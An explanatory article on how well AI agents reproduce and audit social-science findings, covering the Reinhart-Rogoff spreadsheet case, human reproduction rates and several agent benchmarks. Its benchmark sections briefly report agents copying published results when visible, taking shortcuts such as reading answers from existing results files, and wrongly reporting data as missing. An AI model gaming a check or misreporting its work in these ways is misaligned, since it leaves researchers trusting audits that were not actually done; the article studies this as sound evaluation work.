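# Can AI agents be trusted to reproduce and audit contested empirical findings?

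## What reproducing, replicating and auditing a finding mean

An audit of an empirical finding is an examination of a published result that ends in a verdict, stated in words, on whether the finding holds up. The auditor obtains the study's data, repeats the calculations, looks for mistakes and tries other reasonable analyses. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have long done this work by hand, usually one paper at a time, and in the last few years AI agents have begun to do it too. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, write and run code, and act on the output.

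AI agents are attractive largely because checking someone else's paper takes skilled people a good deal of time and earns them little credit. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, warn that AI may reduce the work of producing papers faster than the work of checking them. Whether an agent can take over the checking depends on the kind of check, and researchers use "replication" loosely for several kinds that differ greatly in difficulty.

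### Same data or new data

In *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, Dreber and Johannesson (2023) distinguish reproduction from replication mainly by the data used. Reproduction means obtaining a study's results again from the same data, while replication means testing the same claim on new data. The data, code and instructions that authors deposit with a paper are called a replication package, although they are used for reproduction.

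Their scheme divides reproduction into three forms. In computational reproducibility, an auditor reruns the study's own code on its own data. In recreate reproducibility, an auditor who lacks the code, the prepared dataset or both rebuilds the analysis from the description in the paper. This is hardest when both are missing and the auditor has to go back to the original data source. In robustness reproducibility, an auditor keeps the data and changes the analysis to see whether the result holds under other plausible decisions. Each complete set of choices about variables, sample, controls and statistical model is called a specification.

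A direct replication applies the same design and analysis to a new sample, while a conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different design or analysis. The new sample may come from the same population, a similar one or a different one, so a replication can also fail because the people studied were different.

A successful rerun confirms only that the deposited files produce the published numbers. The rerun repeats any mistakes in the code, and the code will run just as well on invented data.

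### An invented study and its audit

Suppose that researchers test 540 pupils, drop 40 of them for incomplete records, and claim that tutoring raises test scores. They fit a straight line to the remaining 500:

score = a + b × weekly hours of tutoring + error

The number b is the regression coefficient. If b is 2.0, pupils with one more hour of tutoring a week score 2.0 points higher on average. A different 500 pupils would have given a somewhat different number, and the standard error estimates how much b would typically vary from sample to sample. If the standard error is 0.8, the ratio of b to its standard error is 2.5. Researchers conventionally call a coefficient statistically significant when this ratio is beyond about 1.96 in either direction, because a ratio that large would occur in only about 5% of samples if tutoring and scores were unrelated. For a ratio of 2.5, the corresponding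 probability, called the p-value, is about 0.012. This doesn't establish that tutoring caused the higher scores, because parents who pay for tutors may differ in other ways from parents who don't.

The auditor first obtains the files. The researchers have deposited a table of all 540 pupils and the script that analyses it, but not the school records they used to build the table. The auditor can therefore check the analysis but has to trust the steps that produced the table.

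The next step is to run the existing code or rebuild it. The script returns a coefficient of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.8, as published. The auditor then writes new code from the paper's text alone and gets a coefficient of 1.5 and a standard error of 0.7.

A reproduced estimate of 1.5 is 25% lower than an original estimate of 2.0. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues) counts a result as approximately reproduced only if every statistic is within 15% of the original (p-values may differ by up to 0.05), so the attempt fails by that standard. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents, also measures the gap in units of the original standard error and reports how many coefficients fall within 1.96 standard errors of the original. Here the original standard error is 0.8,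 so the gap is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.6 standard errors, which is well within that limit.

A mismatch is a difference between the published number and the audited one, and the auditor has to explain it. The researchers wrote only that they "excluded pupils with incomplete records". Their script drops anyone who missed either of two tests, while the auditor dropped only those who missed the final one. This mismatch comes from a vague sentence and doesn't count against the finding. A gap of the same size would have been serious if the script had scored absent pupils as zero. Kubota and colleagues list missing code, unclear data cleaning, undocumented settings, changed software versions and simple coding errors as the usual causes of failed reproductions. Most of these produce mundane failures, meaning mismatches or missing results that are no evidence against the claim.

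The auditor now tries other specifications. Leaving out the largest school gives 1.8, adding the pupils' age gives 1.7, leaving out pupils who changed school gives 2.2, and adding parents' income gives 1.1, each with a standard error of 0.8. Dreber and Johannesson propose several indicators for summing up such a set:

- The share of estimates that stay significant in the original direction is three out of four, since 1.1 / 0.8 is only 1.4.
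- The relative effect size is the average new estimate divided by the original, 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85.
- The robustness ratio is the typical deviation from the original estimate (the square root of the mean squared deviation, here about 0.5) divided by the original standard error. It comes to about 0.6, so the choice of specification moves the estimate a little over half as much as the luck of the sample does.

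The last step is the verdict, where two auditors can disagree even though both have done the arithmetic correctly. One writes that the finding is robust because three of the four checks support it. The other writes that it fails the only check that matters, because family income is the obvious rival explanation. A decision rule states, before the analysis, which results will count for or against the claim. It would at least have kept the auditors from picking the standard after seeing the numbers. *A Protocol for Structured Robustness Reproductions and Replicability Assessments* (Ankel-Peters, Brodeur and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common structure for such work in economics.

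The choice of standard matters just as much when a study is repeated with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) used thirteen methods to judge whether replications had succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the method.

### Reinhart and Rogoff on debt and growth

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted country data into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP and compared average growth. For 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, mean growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% in the three lower groups, and −0.1% where debt exceeded 90% of GDP. The paper became a main support for austerity policies. It was the only evidence on debt and growth that the Republican congressman Paul Ryan cited in his 2013 budget plan.

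Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's published figures. His professor Robert Pollin at first assumed that Herndon had made a mistake, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had posted data on their website, but without the exact series, years and methods they had used. In April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet. With it, Herndon, Ash and Pollin could closely approximate the published figures and see where they came from (*Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, 2013).

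An averaging formula covered rows 30 to 44 of the sheet instead of 30 to 49, and so missed Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Separately, the calculation left out the first postwar years of Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when all three had high debt. Reinhart and Rogoff had also averaged growth within each country first and then across countries, which gave New Zealand's one remaining high-debt year (1951, at −7.6%) the same weight as 19 British years averaging 2.4%. Finally, a slip in copying had turned −7.6 into −7.9. Herndon and colleagues recalculated the figure for the highest debt group with each combination of these elements:

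| Calculation | Mean growth, debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| All data, every year of every country weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Country weights only | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying slip | −0.1% |

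The spreadsheet error made the case famous, but on its own it moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the change comes from the excluded years and the country weights, which together let a single bad year in New Zealand count as one country in eight. Those were choices about the analysis that people can defend. Rerunning the spreadsheet unchanged would have returned −0.1% every time. Herndon and his co-authors found the problems by reading the formulas and changing them.

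Within three weeks of the critique, Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the coding error and published new figures in *Errata* (2013). Using their own country weights and fuller New Zealand data, they found mean growth in the top group of either 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two historical growth series they used for New Zealand.

The rest stayed in dispute. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, defended the weighting as normal in international finance, where it keeps one country's peculiarities from dominating, and attributed the exclusions to unresolved doubts about the data. Growth in one year resembles growth in the next, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year, and his critics partly grant this. On the exclusions, they answered that the sample had kept the four early postwar years for the United States, and that the American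 economy shrank in three of them.

The two sides' median figures ended up close together. Between the 60–90% debt group and the highest one, median growth falls from 2.9% to 2.5% in Reinhart and Rogoff's corrected figures and from 2.9% to 2.3% in Herndon and colleagues' figures. Rogoff concluded that the negative link between debt and growth still stood, and Herndon and colleagues concluded that growth does not drop sharply at 90%. Both conclusions can be true, but neither settles the policy question, because slow growth also raises debt by reducing tax revenue. Quartz's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data* treats the direction of causation as the key remaining issue.

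### How often human auditors succeed

Any judgement of agents needs a human baseline, and that baseline used to be very low. Dreber and Johannesson describe a 1986 attempt to reproduce 54 macroeconomics papers. The investigators could reproduce only two, largely because they obtained data and code for only nine.

Recent figures are much better for journals that require authors to share their data and code. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026), a *Nature* study with 375 co-authors, covered 110 articles from leading journals with this requirement. More than 85% of the published claims were computationally reproducible. In the robustness checks, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median reanalysed effect was 99% of the original. But 6% of the estimates changed direction, 9% shrank to half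 their size or less, and 16% at least doubled. More experienced teams found lower robustness, so the result of an audit depends partly on who carries it out.

Reproducibility looks weaker in psychology. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates reproductions of social-science papers, had 67 teams examine 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 58.2% were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset and only 28.4% from the raw data. (The percentages fit a base of 67 reports, not 64 articles.) Authors shared the final dataset in full in about three-quarters of cases, but the raw data in less than half. Teams found a coding error or a reporting problem in about 63% of the articles, and in two-fifths of those at least one problem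 could have affected the estimates or their interpretation.

Miske and colleagues drew 600 papers from 62 journals across the social and behavioural sciences, all from 2009 to 2018. They could obtain the authors' data for only 146. Their success rates fall steeply as the auditor has to rebuild more:

| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
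| Data and code | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Data only | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Original sources only | 11.0% | 38.1% |

Auditors cause some of these failures. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, had 85 teams reproduce the same study. Teams with the original code matched the sign and significance of 95.7% of the results, and teams with only a written description matched 89.3%. They matched 76.9% and 48.1% of the results, respectively, to the second decimal place. An agent that fails to match a published number is therefore doing what trained people also do quite often. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compare people and agents directly in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*.

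### Findings without an answer key

All these rates come from comparing results with published numbers. That works for rerunning and rebuilding, where the target is known even if it later proves wrong, but not for a contested finding, which is an empirical claim that informed people dispute.

The link between debt and growth is one contested finding. Kubota and colleagues mention two more. One is the claim that legal abortion reduced crime in the United States, where critics found coding errors and questioned the specification. The other is the claim that colonial institutions explain the present wealth of nations, where the core results proved sensitive to the coding of historical variables and the selection of colonies. In each case, some of the criticism concerns plain mistakes, which anyone with the files can confirm. The rest concerns which years, places, controls or weights a sensible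 analyst would choose. Experts disagree about those choices, as did the many research teams who analysed a single immigration dataset.

So nobody can check the verdict of such an audit against an agreed answer. Grading it against the original paper or the best-known critique would reward the auditor for agreeing with that side. Others can still check whether the numbers came from the data, whether the reported errors are real, which specifications the auditor ran and left out, and whether the decision rule existed before the results did.

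## Running the authors' own code

The simplest check in an audit is to run the authors' code again. In the invented tutoring study, that took one script and one table. Real packages can be much larger. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 112 social science papers whose packages averaged 142 files and 4.2 gigabytes. Many packages also don't run as deposited, so much of an agent's work is repairing them. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) cites a finding that about 74% of shared scripts in R, a statistics language, failed on a freshly set-up computer.

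### What an agent does with a package

The agent starts by listing the files and reading the README, a text file in which the authors explain what the package contains and how to run it. It then looks for the script that starts the analysis and the data it loads. Sometimes the script is missing. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) describes a package that held only saved R objects, with no script to produce the results from them. An agent can also wrongly conclude that something is missing. In one of Hu and colleagues' packages, two data files were in a different folder from the code, and two early agents, AutoGPT and CORE-Agent, reported missing data without searching the rest of the package.

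Next the agent installs the software. More than half of Hu and colleagues' packages use only Stata, a statistics program that requires a paid licence. Without Stata, the agent has to translate the script into another language. Free software can cause problems too, because new versions can break old scripts. For example, version 2 of the Python data library pandas removed a common function, so older scripts that call it crash unless the agent edits the call or installs an older version. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could run the code from a study of French attitudes to carbon taxes only after switching to an old version of R.

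Scripts often name folders that exist only on the author's computer, such as C:/Users/ or D:/Dropbox/. The agent replaces these with the folder it is working in and creates any missing output folders. Some R scripts also stop with an error if RStudio, the program in which many researchers write their code, isn't running.

Scripts that clean the data have to run before scripts that analyse it. Skipping a step can produce a wrong number without any error message, as happened when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 left out the preprocessing in a study of drug data. Unnecessary steps can also use up the time allowed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had to produce one figure from a study of political news. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), it traced the figure to two scripts, ran only those and finished quickly. In OpenCode, another scaffold, the same model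 tried to install a component that the figure didn't need, and ran out of time.

Then the code has to run to the end. In one package, a machine-learning program crashed because the path to the working folder was too long for the operating system. Several agents found the cause and changed a single setting. Another study would have required training 40 models. The agent estimated this would take more than ten days and stopped to ask the researcher, who agreed to use models the authors had already trained.

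Finally, the agent has to find the requested number in the output, and even this step can go wrong. In another run on the drug study, GPT-5.4 computed four accuracy scores and then reported the wrong one.

Most obstacles arise during setup, but agents usually overcome them. Nadgir and colleagues counted 122 obstacles in 25 runs by GPT-5.4, of which 74 arose during setup, 40 while the code was running, and 8 while the agent was extracting or reporting results. In a separate set of 390 runs, 56 failed. The largest group, 18 runs, gave the wrong quantity or a wrong calculation. Another 17 ran out of time, mostly after repeated attempted repairs, and only 6 failed outright because of missing or incompatible software. A wrong quantity is worse for an auditor than a crash because the output contains no sign of the error.

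The agents are poor at noticing such errors. Nadgir and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, how confident they were after each task. The models were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none clearly beat chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Runs also succeeded more often when the agent found and fixed the cause of an error (95.2%) than when it abandoned the authors' code and wrote its own (67.8%). The gap was just as large (96% against 68%) in the 26 packages where some runs fixed the code and others rewrote it, which suggests that it isn't simply due to agents rewriting the code when a package is harder.

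An agent also benefits from being able to inspect the package's files and run its code. Shah and colleagues planted errors in five R studies that had run correctly, creating 130 broken versions. The errors ranged from wrong paths and typos to missing functions and blocks of code. In the first test, a program sent a language model the broken script and the error message, ran the model's corrected script, and repeated this up to five times. This restored the original results in 31–79% of cases, depending on the difficulty of the errors and the amount of background in the prompt. Two agents that could open files and run code themselves restored them in 69–96%. Both agents used the open model Qwen3-Coder, which was also one of the three models in the first test.

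### Results on 54 social science papers

To measure how often agents complete all these steps, Alizadeh and colleagues used SocSci-Repro-Bench (June 2026), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with known answers. Its 54 papers come from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers searched for 13 topics, such as polarisation, misinformation and inequality, mainly in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and related journals, and took the top 25 results for each. A GPT model picked out the papers that included the location of their data and code. The researchers discarded papers without usable data or code in R, Python or Stata. They ran the code of the rest and kept only the papers whose code produced at least two figures or tables from the main text.

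They ran each remaining package three times by hand and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time. They dropped one question about a study of vaccine misinformation, for example, because the three runs gave 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. From the stable results they wrote between two and seven questions per paper, 221 in all. Of these, 89 require a number, 87 the interpretation of a plot (such as which measure has the highest coefficient), 29 a yes or no, and 6 a label on a plot. The other 10 are deliberately impossible to answer. The package for a study of cheating in surveys, for instance, includes the German sample but not the American one, so the right answer to a question about the American respondents is "No Data".

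Three research assistants removed titles, authors' names, preregistrations and results files from the packages so that the agents would have to compute the answers. Claude Code then searched the packages for details they had missed. Each agent went through the whole set three times, without web search or human help. The instructions for each paper named the main scripts to run and those to skip, so the agents had less work to do to find the right order.

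| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Range across the three runs | 92.6–94.5% | 58.4–65.3% |
| Papers with every question correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Questions without an answer | 0% | 17.8% |
| Correct among questions answered | 93.4% | 75.5% |
| Impossible questions recognised | 100% | 100% |

Missing answers explain only part of the gap for Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, since about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. It failed to answer most often on Stata packages, where it returned nothing for 38.9% of the questions. Claude Code got every Python question right, along with 94.4% of the Stata questions and 91.9% of the R questions.

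The scores for whole papers are lower because one wrong answer spoils a paper, and the average paper has about four questions (221 / 54 = 4.1). If mistakes fell at random, an agent with 93.4% of questions right would get four out of four in

0.934 × 0.934 × 0.934 × 0.934 = 0.76

or 76% of papers, close to the 78.0% that Claude Code achieved. The same calculation for Codex gives 0.621⁴ = 0.15, far below its actual 35.8%. Codex's mistakes must therefore cluster in certain papers, as one would expect if a package that doesn't run takes several questions down with it. An auditor should care more about the score for whole papers. Even Claude Code got something wrong in more than a fifth of them, although all of them came with code that worked.

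People had already reproduced every result in the benchmark, apart from the ten impossible questions, so a wrong answer is the agent's mistake and not the authors'. The scores therefore measure the agents' performance, not how much of social science is reproducible. The 93.4% is not comparable to the 85% of published claims that Brodeur's human teams reproduced in economics and political science, because those teams didn't know beforehand which packages would work.

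A real auditor, like those teams, has to decide whether a failure lies in the package or in the audit. The ten impossible questions are only a weak test of this ability. Both agents recognised all ten, but the questions offered "No Data" as an answer, and both agents did worse when they also had the published paper to copy from.

### CORE-Bench, from 21% to solved

Two years earlier, agents failed at most such work. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) set tasks at three levels of difficulty, based on 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science. At the easiest level, the agent received the output of a successful run and only had to find the right numbers in it. At the middle level, it received a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for rebuilding the authors' software environment. At the hardest level, it had only the README, code and data. The best agent,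 CORE-Agent with OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 60% of the tasks at the easiest level and 21% at the hardest.

The packages came from CodeOcean, a website where authors deposit code with a working software environment. Siegel and colleagues kept only those that ran in under 45 minutes and that they could reproduce themselves. They graded answers against the code's output and did not check whether the paper reported the same numbers, so an agent could score full marks on a paper whose published tables were wrong.

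By August 2025, Opus 4.1 had raised the best score at the hardest level to 51.1%, according to the public leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*. In November, the newer Opus 4.5 scored only 42.2% in the same CORE-Agent scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. The benchmark's makers checked his results, found grading errors in nine tasks, and raised the score to 95%. They declared the benchmark solved on 3 December 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The run cost $87 for 45 papers, or about $2 a paper.

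Some of that success didn't require reproducing anything. When Nadgir and colleagues read the records of the agents' runs, they found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In several tasks an agent could read the answer from a results file that was already in the package. In another it could guess which line in a plot was blue, because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Nadgir and colleagues removed or repaired the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, but the scores stayed high:

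| Model | Scaffold | Score on the corrected 39 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex CLI | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning effort) | Codex CLI | 94.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning effort) | CORE-Agent | 51.3% |

Differences of a few points mean little with 39 tasks. The two GPT-5.4 rows differ by more than that, which shows that a score depends on both the model and the scaffold. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, OpenAI's models scored between 84% and 100% in Codex CLI.

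GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4% on CORE-Bench, where a task covers a whole paper and counts only if every answer is right. By the same standard, it got only 35.8% of papers right on SocSci-Repro-Bench. Part of the gap is because CORE-Bench's replication packages come from CodeOcean, where packages are tidier than most, and none of them use Stata. When Alizadeh and colleagues ran their own Codex setup on CORE-Bench's social science papers, with identifying details removed, it got 69.0% of the papers right.

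The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team ran the tests. Nadgir and colleagues allowed web access and left identifying details in the packages, which may have let agents look up some answers. Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web search and told Codex to write a new script for each package, translating Stata code into R, which is the riskier kind of repair. But with the simpler instructions that Claude Code received, Codex's score was even lower, at 47.2% of questions rather than 62.1%. The 62.1% is therefore a result for one model with one set of instructions, and a poor measure of what GPT-5.3-Codex can do at its best.

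### Asking agents for a grade

Hu and colleagues gave agents a harder job in 2025. The agent received a paper, its package and a list of the main findings, and had to grade the paper's reproducibility from 1 to 4. A 1 meant the main findings couldn't be reproduced, a 2 meant the code had minor errors or inconsistencies, a 3 meant only the reporting was slightly off, such as a rounding error, and a 4 meant everything reproduced. Hu and colleagues took the correct grades from reports that human experts had already published on each of the 112 papers.

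The best of three existing agents, CORE-Agent, gave the right grade for 21.4% of the papers, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. It fell below chance because it produced a valid grade for only 46.4% of the papers. A little under half of those grades were right. Hu and colleagues then built REPRO-Agent by adding instructions to CORE-Agent, such as a fixed order of work, a reminder to enter a provisional grade at the start, and a warning that Stata writes its error messages to a separate file. REPRO-Agent graded 36.6% of the papers correctly. That is still low. Since 48 of the 112 papers deserved a 4, an agent that gave every paper a 4 would have scored 43%.

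Agents failed perfectly reproducible papers because they couldn't find a file, couldn't install a library, missed a Stata error message or compared the numbers wrongly. They also passed papers whose main findings couldn't be reproduced, and they had both inspected the code and compared the results in fewer than half of those cases. All of these agents used GPT-4o, as did the agent that scored 21% on CORE-Bench, so the scores are for agents from 2024, not current ones.

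### People working with and without an agent

Nadgir and colleagues also tried a newer agent on papers that weren't all known to be reproducible. Five of the researchers, all with a master's degree in data science, attempted to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, half in machine learning and half in social science. The Institute for Replication had already assessed the social science papers, and Nadgir and colleagues deliberately included two that had not reproduced perfectly. The team didn't know beforehand whether the machine learning results would reproduce. The five researchers made 25 attempts with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and 25 without AI, assigned at random and limited to three hours each.

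Attempts by hand took about 2.1 times as long as attempts with the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the manual attempts hit the time limit and none of the others did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, it needed no help after a person had started it. In the other six, the help ranged from a minor suggestion, or approval of the agent's proposed fix, to a complete change of direction. One agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data until the evaluator told it to consult the paper, and another wrongly used the settings in the code instead of those in the paper.

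Evaluators reproduced the published number, exactly or within the variation expected between runs, in 18 of 25 attempts with the agent and 15 of 25 by hand. They had co-written the study, knew when they were using the agent, and had chosen papers whose code they expected to run in under 45 minutes, so the time saved may differ elsewhere. Nadgir and colleagues had only the published numbers to compare with, not verified output from the code, so the seven misses with the agent could be due to the package or the agent.

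## Repeating a study without the authors' code or on new data

If an agent has to write the code itself, the audit tests whether the analysis the authors describe leads to the numbers they published, which a rerun doesn't test. But a mismatch is harder to explain, since the fault can lie in the paper's wording, the authors' code or the agent's code. People also find this work harder, as Miske and colleagues' human analysts did when they had data but no code.

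### From the paper's text to new code

Kohler and colleagues built a system that breaks a paper into parts and has an agent rebuild the analysis. They ran it on 48 papers from economics and political science journals. The Institute for Replication had classified all 48 as fully reproducible, so the authors' code produced the published numbers.

First, a language model reads the whole paper and writes out the method. Its description covers the datasets, the filters, how each variable is constructed and, for every table, the row and column labels and the regression formula. The model must also follow cross-references to replace phrases such as "socio-demographic controls" with a list of named variables. It must leave out all results, even the direction of an effect.

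Next, the system uses a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to read each results table from an image of the page and record every number, its type (a coefficient or a standard error, for example) and its significance stars. This record serves as the answer key, and the agent gets a copy of each table without the numbers and stars. Kohler and colleagues checked 24 of the recorded tables by hand and found only small mistakes, in the second or third decimal place of some sideways or multi-page tables. GPT-5-mini also chooses the data files, taking the least processed version in the package so that the agent has to redo the cleaning.

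The agent then works from the description, the blank tables and the data, and writes one Python script per table. It can't see the paper or the original code, because agents in early trials often copied the published results when they could see them. No original package was written purely in Python. Most used Stata or R, with an average of 5,599 lines of code.

An ordinary program compares the completed tables with the answer key, cell by cell. A number gets an A if it is within 2% of the original, a B within 20%, a C within 40% and a D within 60%. Anything further off, or with the wrong sign, gets an E, and a missing number gets an F. The program ignores the Fs and averages the cell grades into a grade for each table, then the table grades into a grade for the paper.

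Finally, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI examines the numbers that did not get an A. It finds the responsible lines in the authors' code and the agent's code and describes how they differ. A language model then traces each difference to a source. The data may be missing from the package, the authors' text may omit or contradict what their code does, the extraction may have lost a detail, or the agent may have ignored the description.

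### How close the rebuilt numbers came

Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. Depending on the combination, 75% to 91% of the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the original. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 68%, only a little below the weakest combination. GPT-5.4 ranked first in the OpenCode scaffold and last in a simpler one, mini-SWE-agent. In OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other combinations, read many more files, and cost more.

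More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published value, but this is a loose standard. In the invented tutoring study, the published coefficient was 2.0 and its standard error was 0.8, so any rebuilt coefficient between about 0.4 and 3.6 would pass. An auditor who got 0.5 would match the paper by this measure, even though that effect is only a quarter of the published one.

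The stricter letter grades look less good. The best combination earned an A or a B on about 63% of papers, and at most about a fifth of papers earned an A. These figures also leave out whatever the agents failed to produce. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode filled in 86% of the coefficients, so if the missing ones count as failures, its sign agreement falls from 91% to roughly

0.91 × 0.86 = 0.78

or 78%. With missing numbers included, a different combination comes out best at the level of whole papers.

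In an informal inspection, Kohler and colleagues found that most of the largest gaps came from harmless mismatches in units, as when a paper reports dollars and its dataset is in cents. Others came from an agent choosing the wrong file among several similar ones.

The results also change when the same agent repeats the task. Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex CLI (with GPT-5.4) rebuild 20 of the papers three times each. More than 80% of tables stayed within one grade across the three runs, but when the same coefficient was compared between two runs, the values differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25–32% of comparisons. Several cells can change without affecting a table's grade because the grade averages over the whole table, which has 64 cells on average (14,214 / 222).

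Contested findings often rest on one or two coefficients. If two runs of the agent give very different estimates of such a coefficient, they can't both match the published number, and an auditor who ran the agent only once wouldn't know which kind of run it was. Repeating the run is therefore a basic precaution, though it doesn't protect against a mistake that the agent makes every time.

### The undisclosed party code

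One table in an *Economic Journal* paper depends on who in the data is a Democrat. The dataset codes parties as numbers, and the authors didn't say in the paper which number stands for which party. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 assumed that 100 meant Democrat, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. Claude Code got a C for the table and OpenCode got a B.

A little algebra shows how much damage such a guess can do. Suppose there are only two parties and the authors estimate

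outcome = a + b × Democrat

where Democrat is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. An agent that swaps the codes puts a 1 where the authors have a 0. Since Democrat = 1 − Republican, it is really estimating

outcome = (a + b) − b × Republican

and it reports −b under the label "Democrat", with the same standard error and the same p-value. The script runs without an error and the output looks as precise as the original, but the conclusion is reversed. In practice, an auditor could often catch this by counting the people with each code and comparing the counts with the known size of the parties.

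Kohler and colleagues describe two similar cases. In one, the agents had to guess which of several survey codes meant support for the Democrats. In the other, the original authors had reported an F-statistic (a measure of how strongly a set of variables predicts another) without saying which version they used. Claude Code used a Python library's default version, while OpenCode worked out by hand the version that the original authors' Stata command produces. OpenCode got the higher grade in both cases.

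In all three cases, both agents faced the same gap in the paper, but it led to a larger mismatch for one of them. So the number of mismatches that auditors attribute to unclear writing depends partly on how well the agent guesses the missing details, and a match doesn't prove that the authors described their method completely.

### Who gets the blame for a mismatch

Across all seven combinations, the system traced most differences to the papers, in which the authors had left out or misdescribed something that their code does. The agents' own mistakes were the second most common cause, and they made up a much smaller share of the total for the strongest agents. Kohler and colleagues call the first group "original errors", but these are errors in describing the analysis and needn't affect the finding.

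This ranking is uncertain. Kohler and colleagues checked 53 of the reported differences by hand, all from four short papers, and confirmed 49 as meaningful. The system was much less reliable at identifying the source of a difference. Of the 49 source labels, the human checkers confirmed 33, rejected 6 and were unsure about 10. People also find this hard. When two of them independently reviewed the same 27 differences, they gave the same answer about the source label in only 13 cases.

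One published example shows how the labels go wrong. A survey experiment on punishment and voting used a specialised R routine to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. All seven agents replaced the routine with something simpler, such as a difference in means or an ordinary regression. The system labelled the substitution a mistake by the agent for Claude Code, but an omission in the paper for the other six. The agents' calculations differed somewhat, but all seven agents had read the same description.

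The labels also depend on the model that assigns them. Kohler and colleagues had Opus 4.6 relabel 334 differences from a subset of ten papers. GPT-5.4 had attributed 32.6% of them to the agent, and Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%. By Opus 4.6's labels, agents' mistakes could well be the largest group in that subset, since the remaining 55.4% includes unclear papers, missing data, faulty extraction and unknown causes. The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that unclear papers cause many of the mismatches, but an auditor shouldn't rely on a model's label for the cause of a particular one.

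### From a claim to an analysis

An agent can also start from a claim stated in words instead of a table. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave agents 180 published claims from psychology, economics and political science. Trained social scientists had rewritten each claim in plain language, for example that one condition increases an outcome relative to another. The agent received the claim, the paper and a dataset, but no code. It had to choose one reasonable analysis, run it, and conclude that the data supported the claim, pointed in the opposite direction or were inconclusive. The researchers ran the agent five times independently on each study and took the majority conclusion. The main model was Opus 4.7.

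To compare such different studies, Holtdirk and colleagues converted every result into Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. For a coefficient, the conversion amounts to

d = 2t / √df

where t is the coefficient divided by its standard error and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. In the tutoring study t is 2.5 and df is 498, so d is 5 / 22.3, or about 0.22. Holtdirk and colleagues counted an effect size as recovered if the average of the five runs was within 0.05 of the original.

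In 11 studies, no run gave a usable effect size. Among the other 169, the agent reached the paper's conclusion in 80% and recovered the effect size in 24%, or in 50% with a looser tolerance of 0.20. GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.1 did slightly better on effect sizes (34% and 31%) and about the same on conclusions (81% and 83%).

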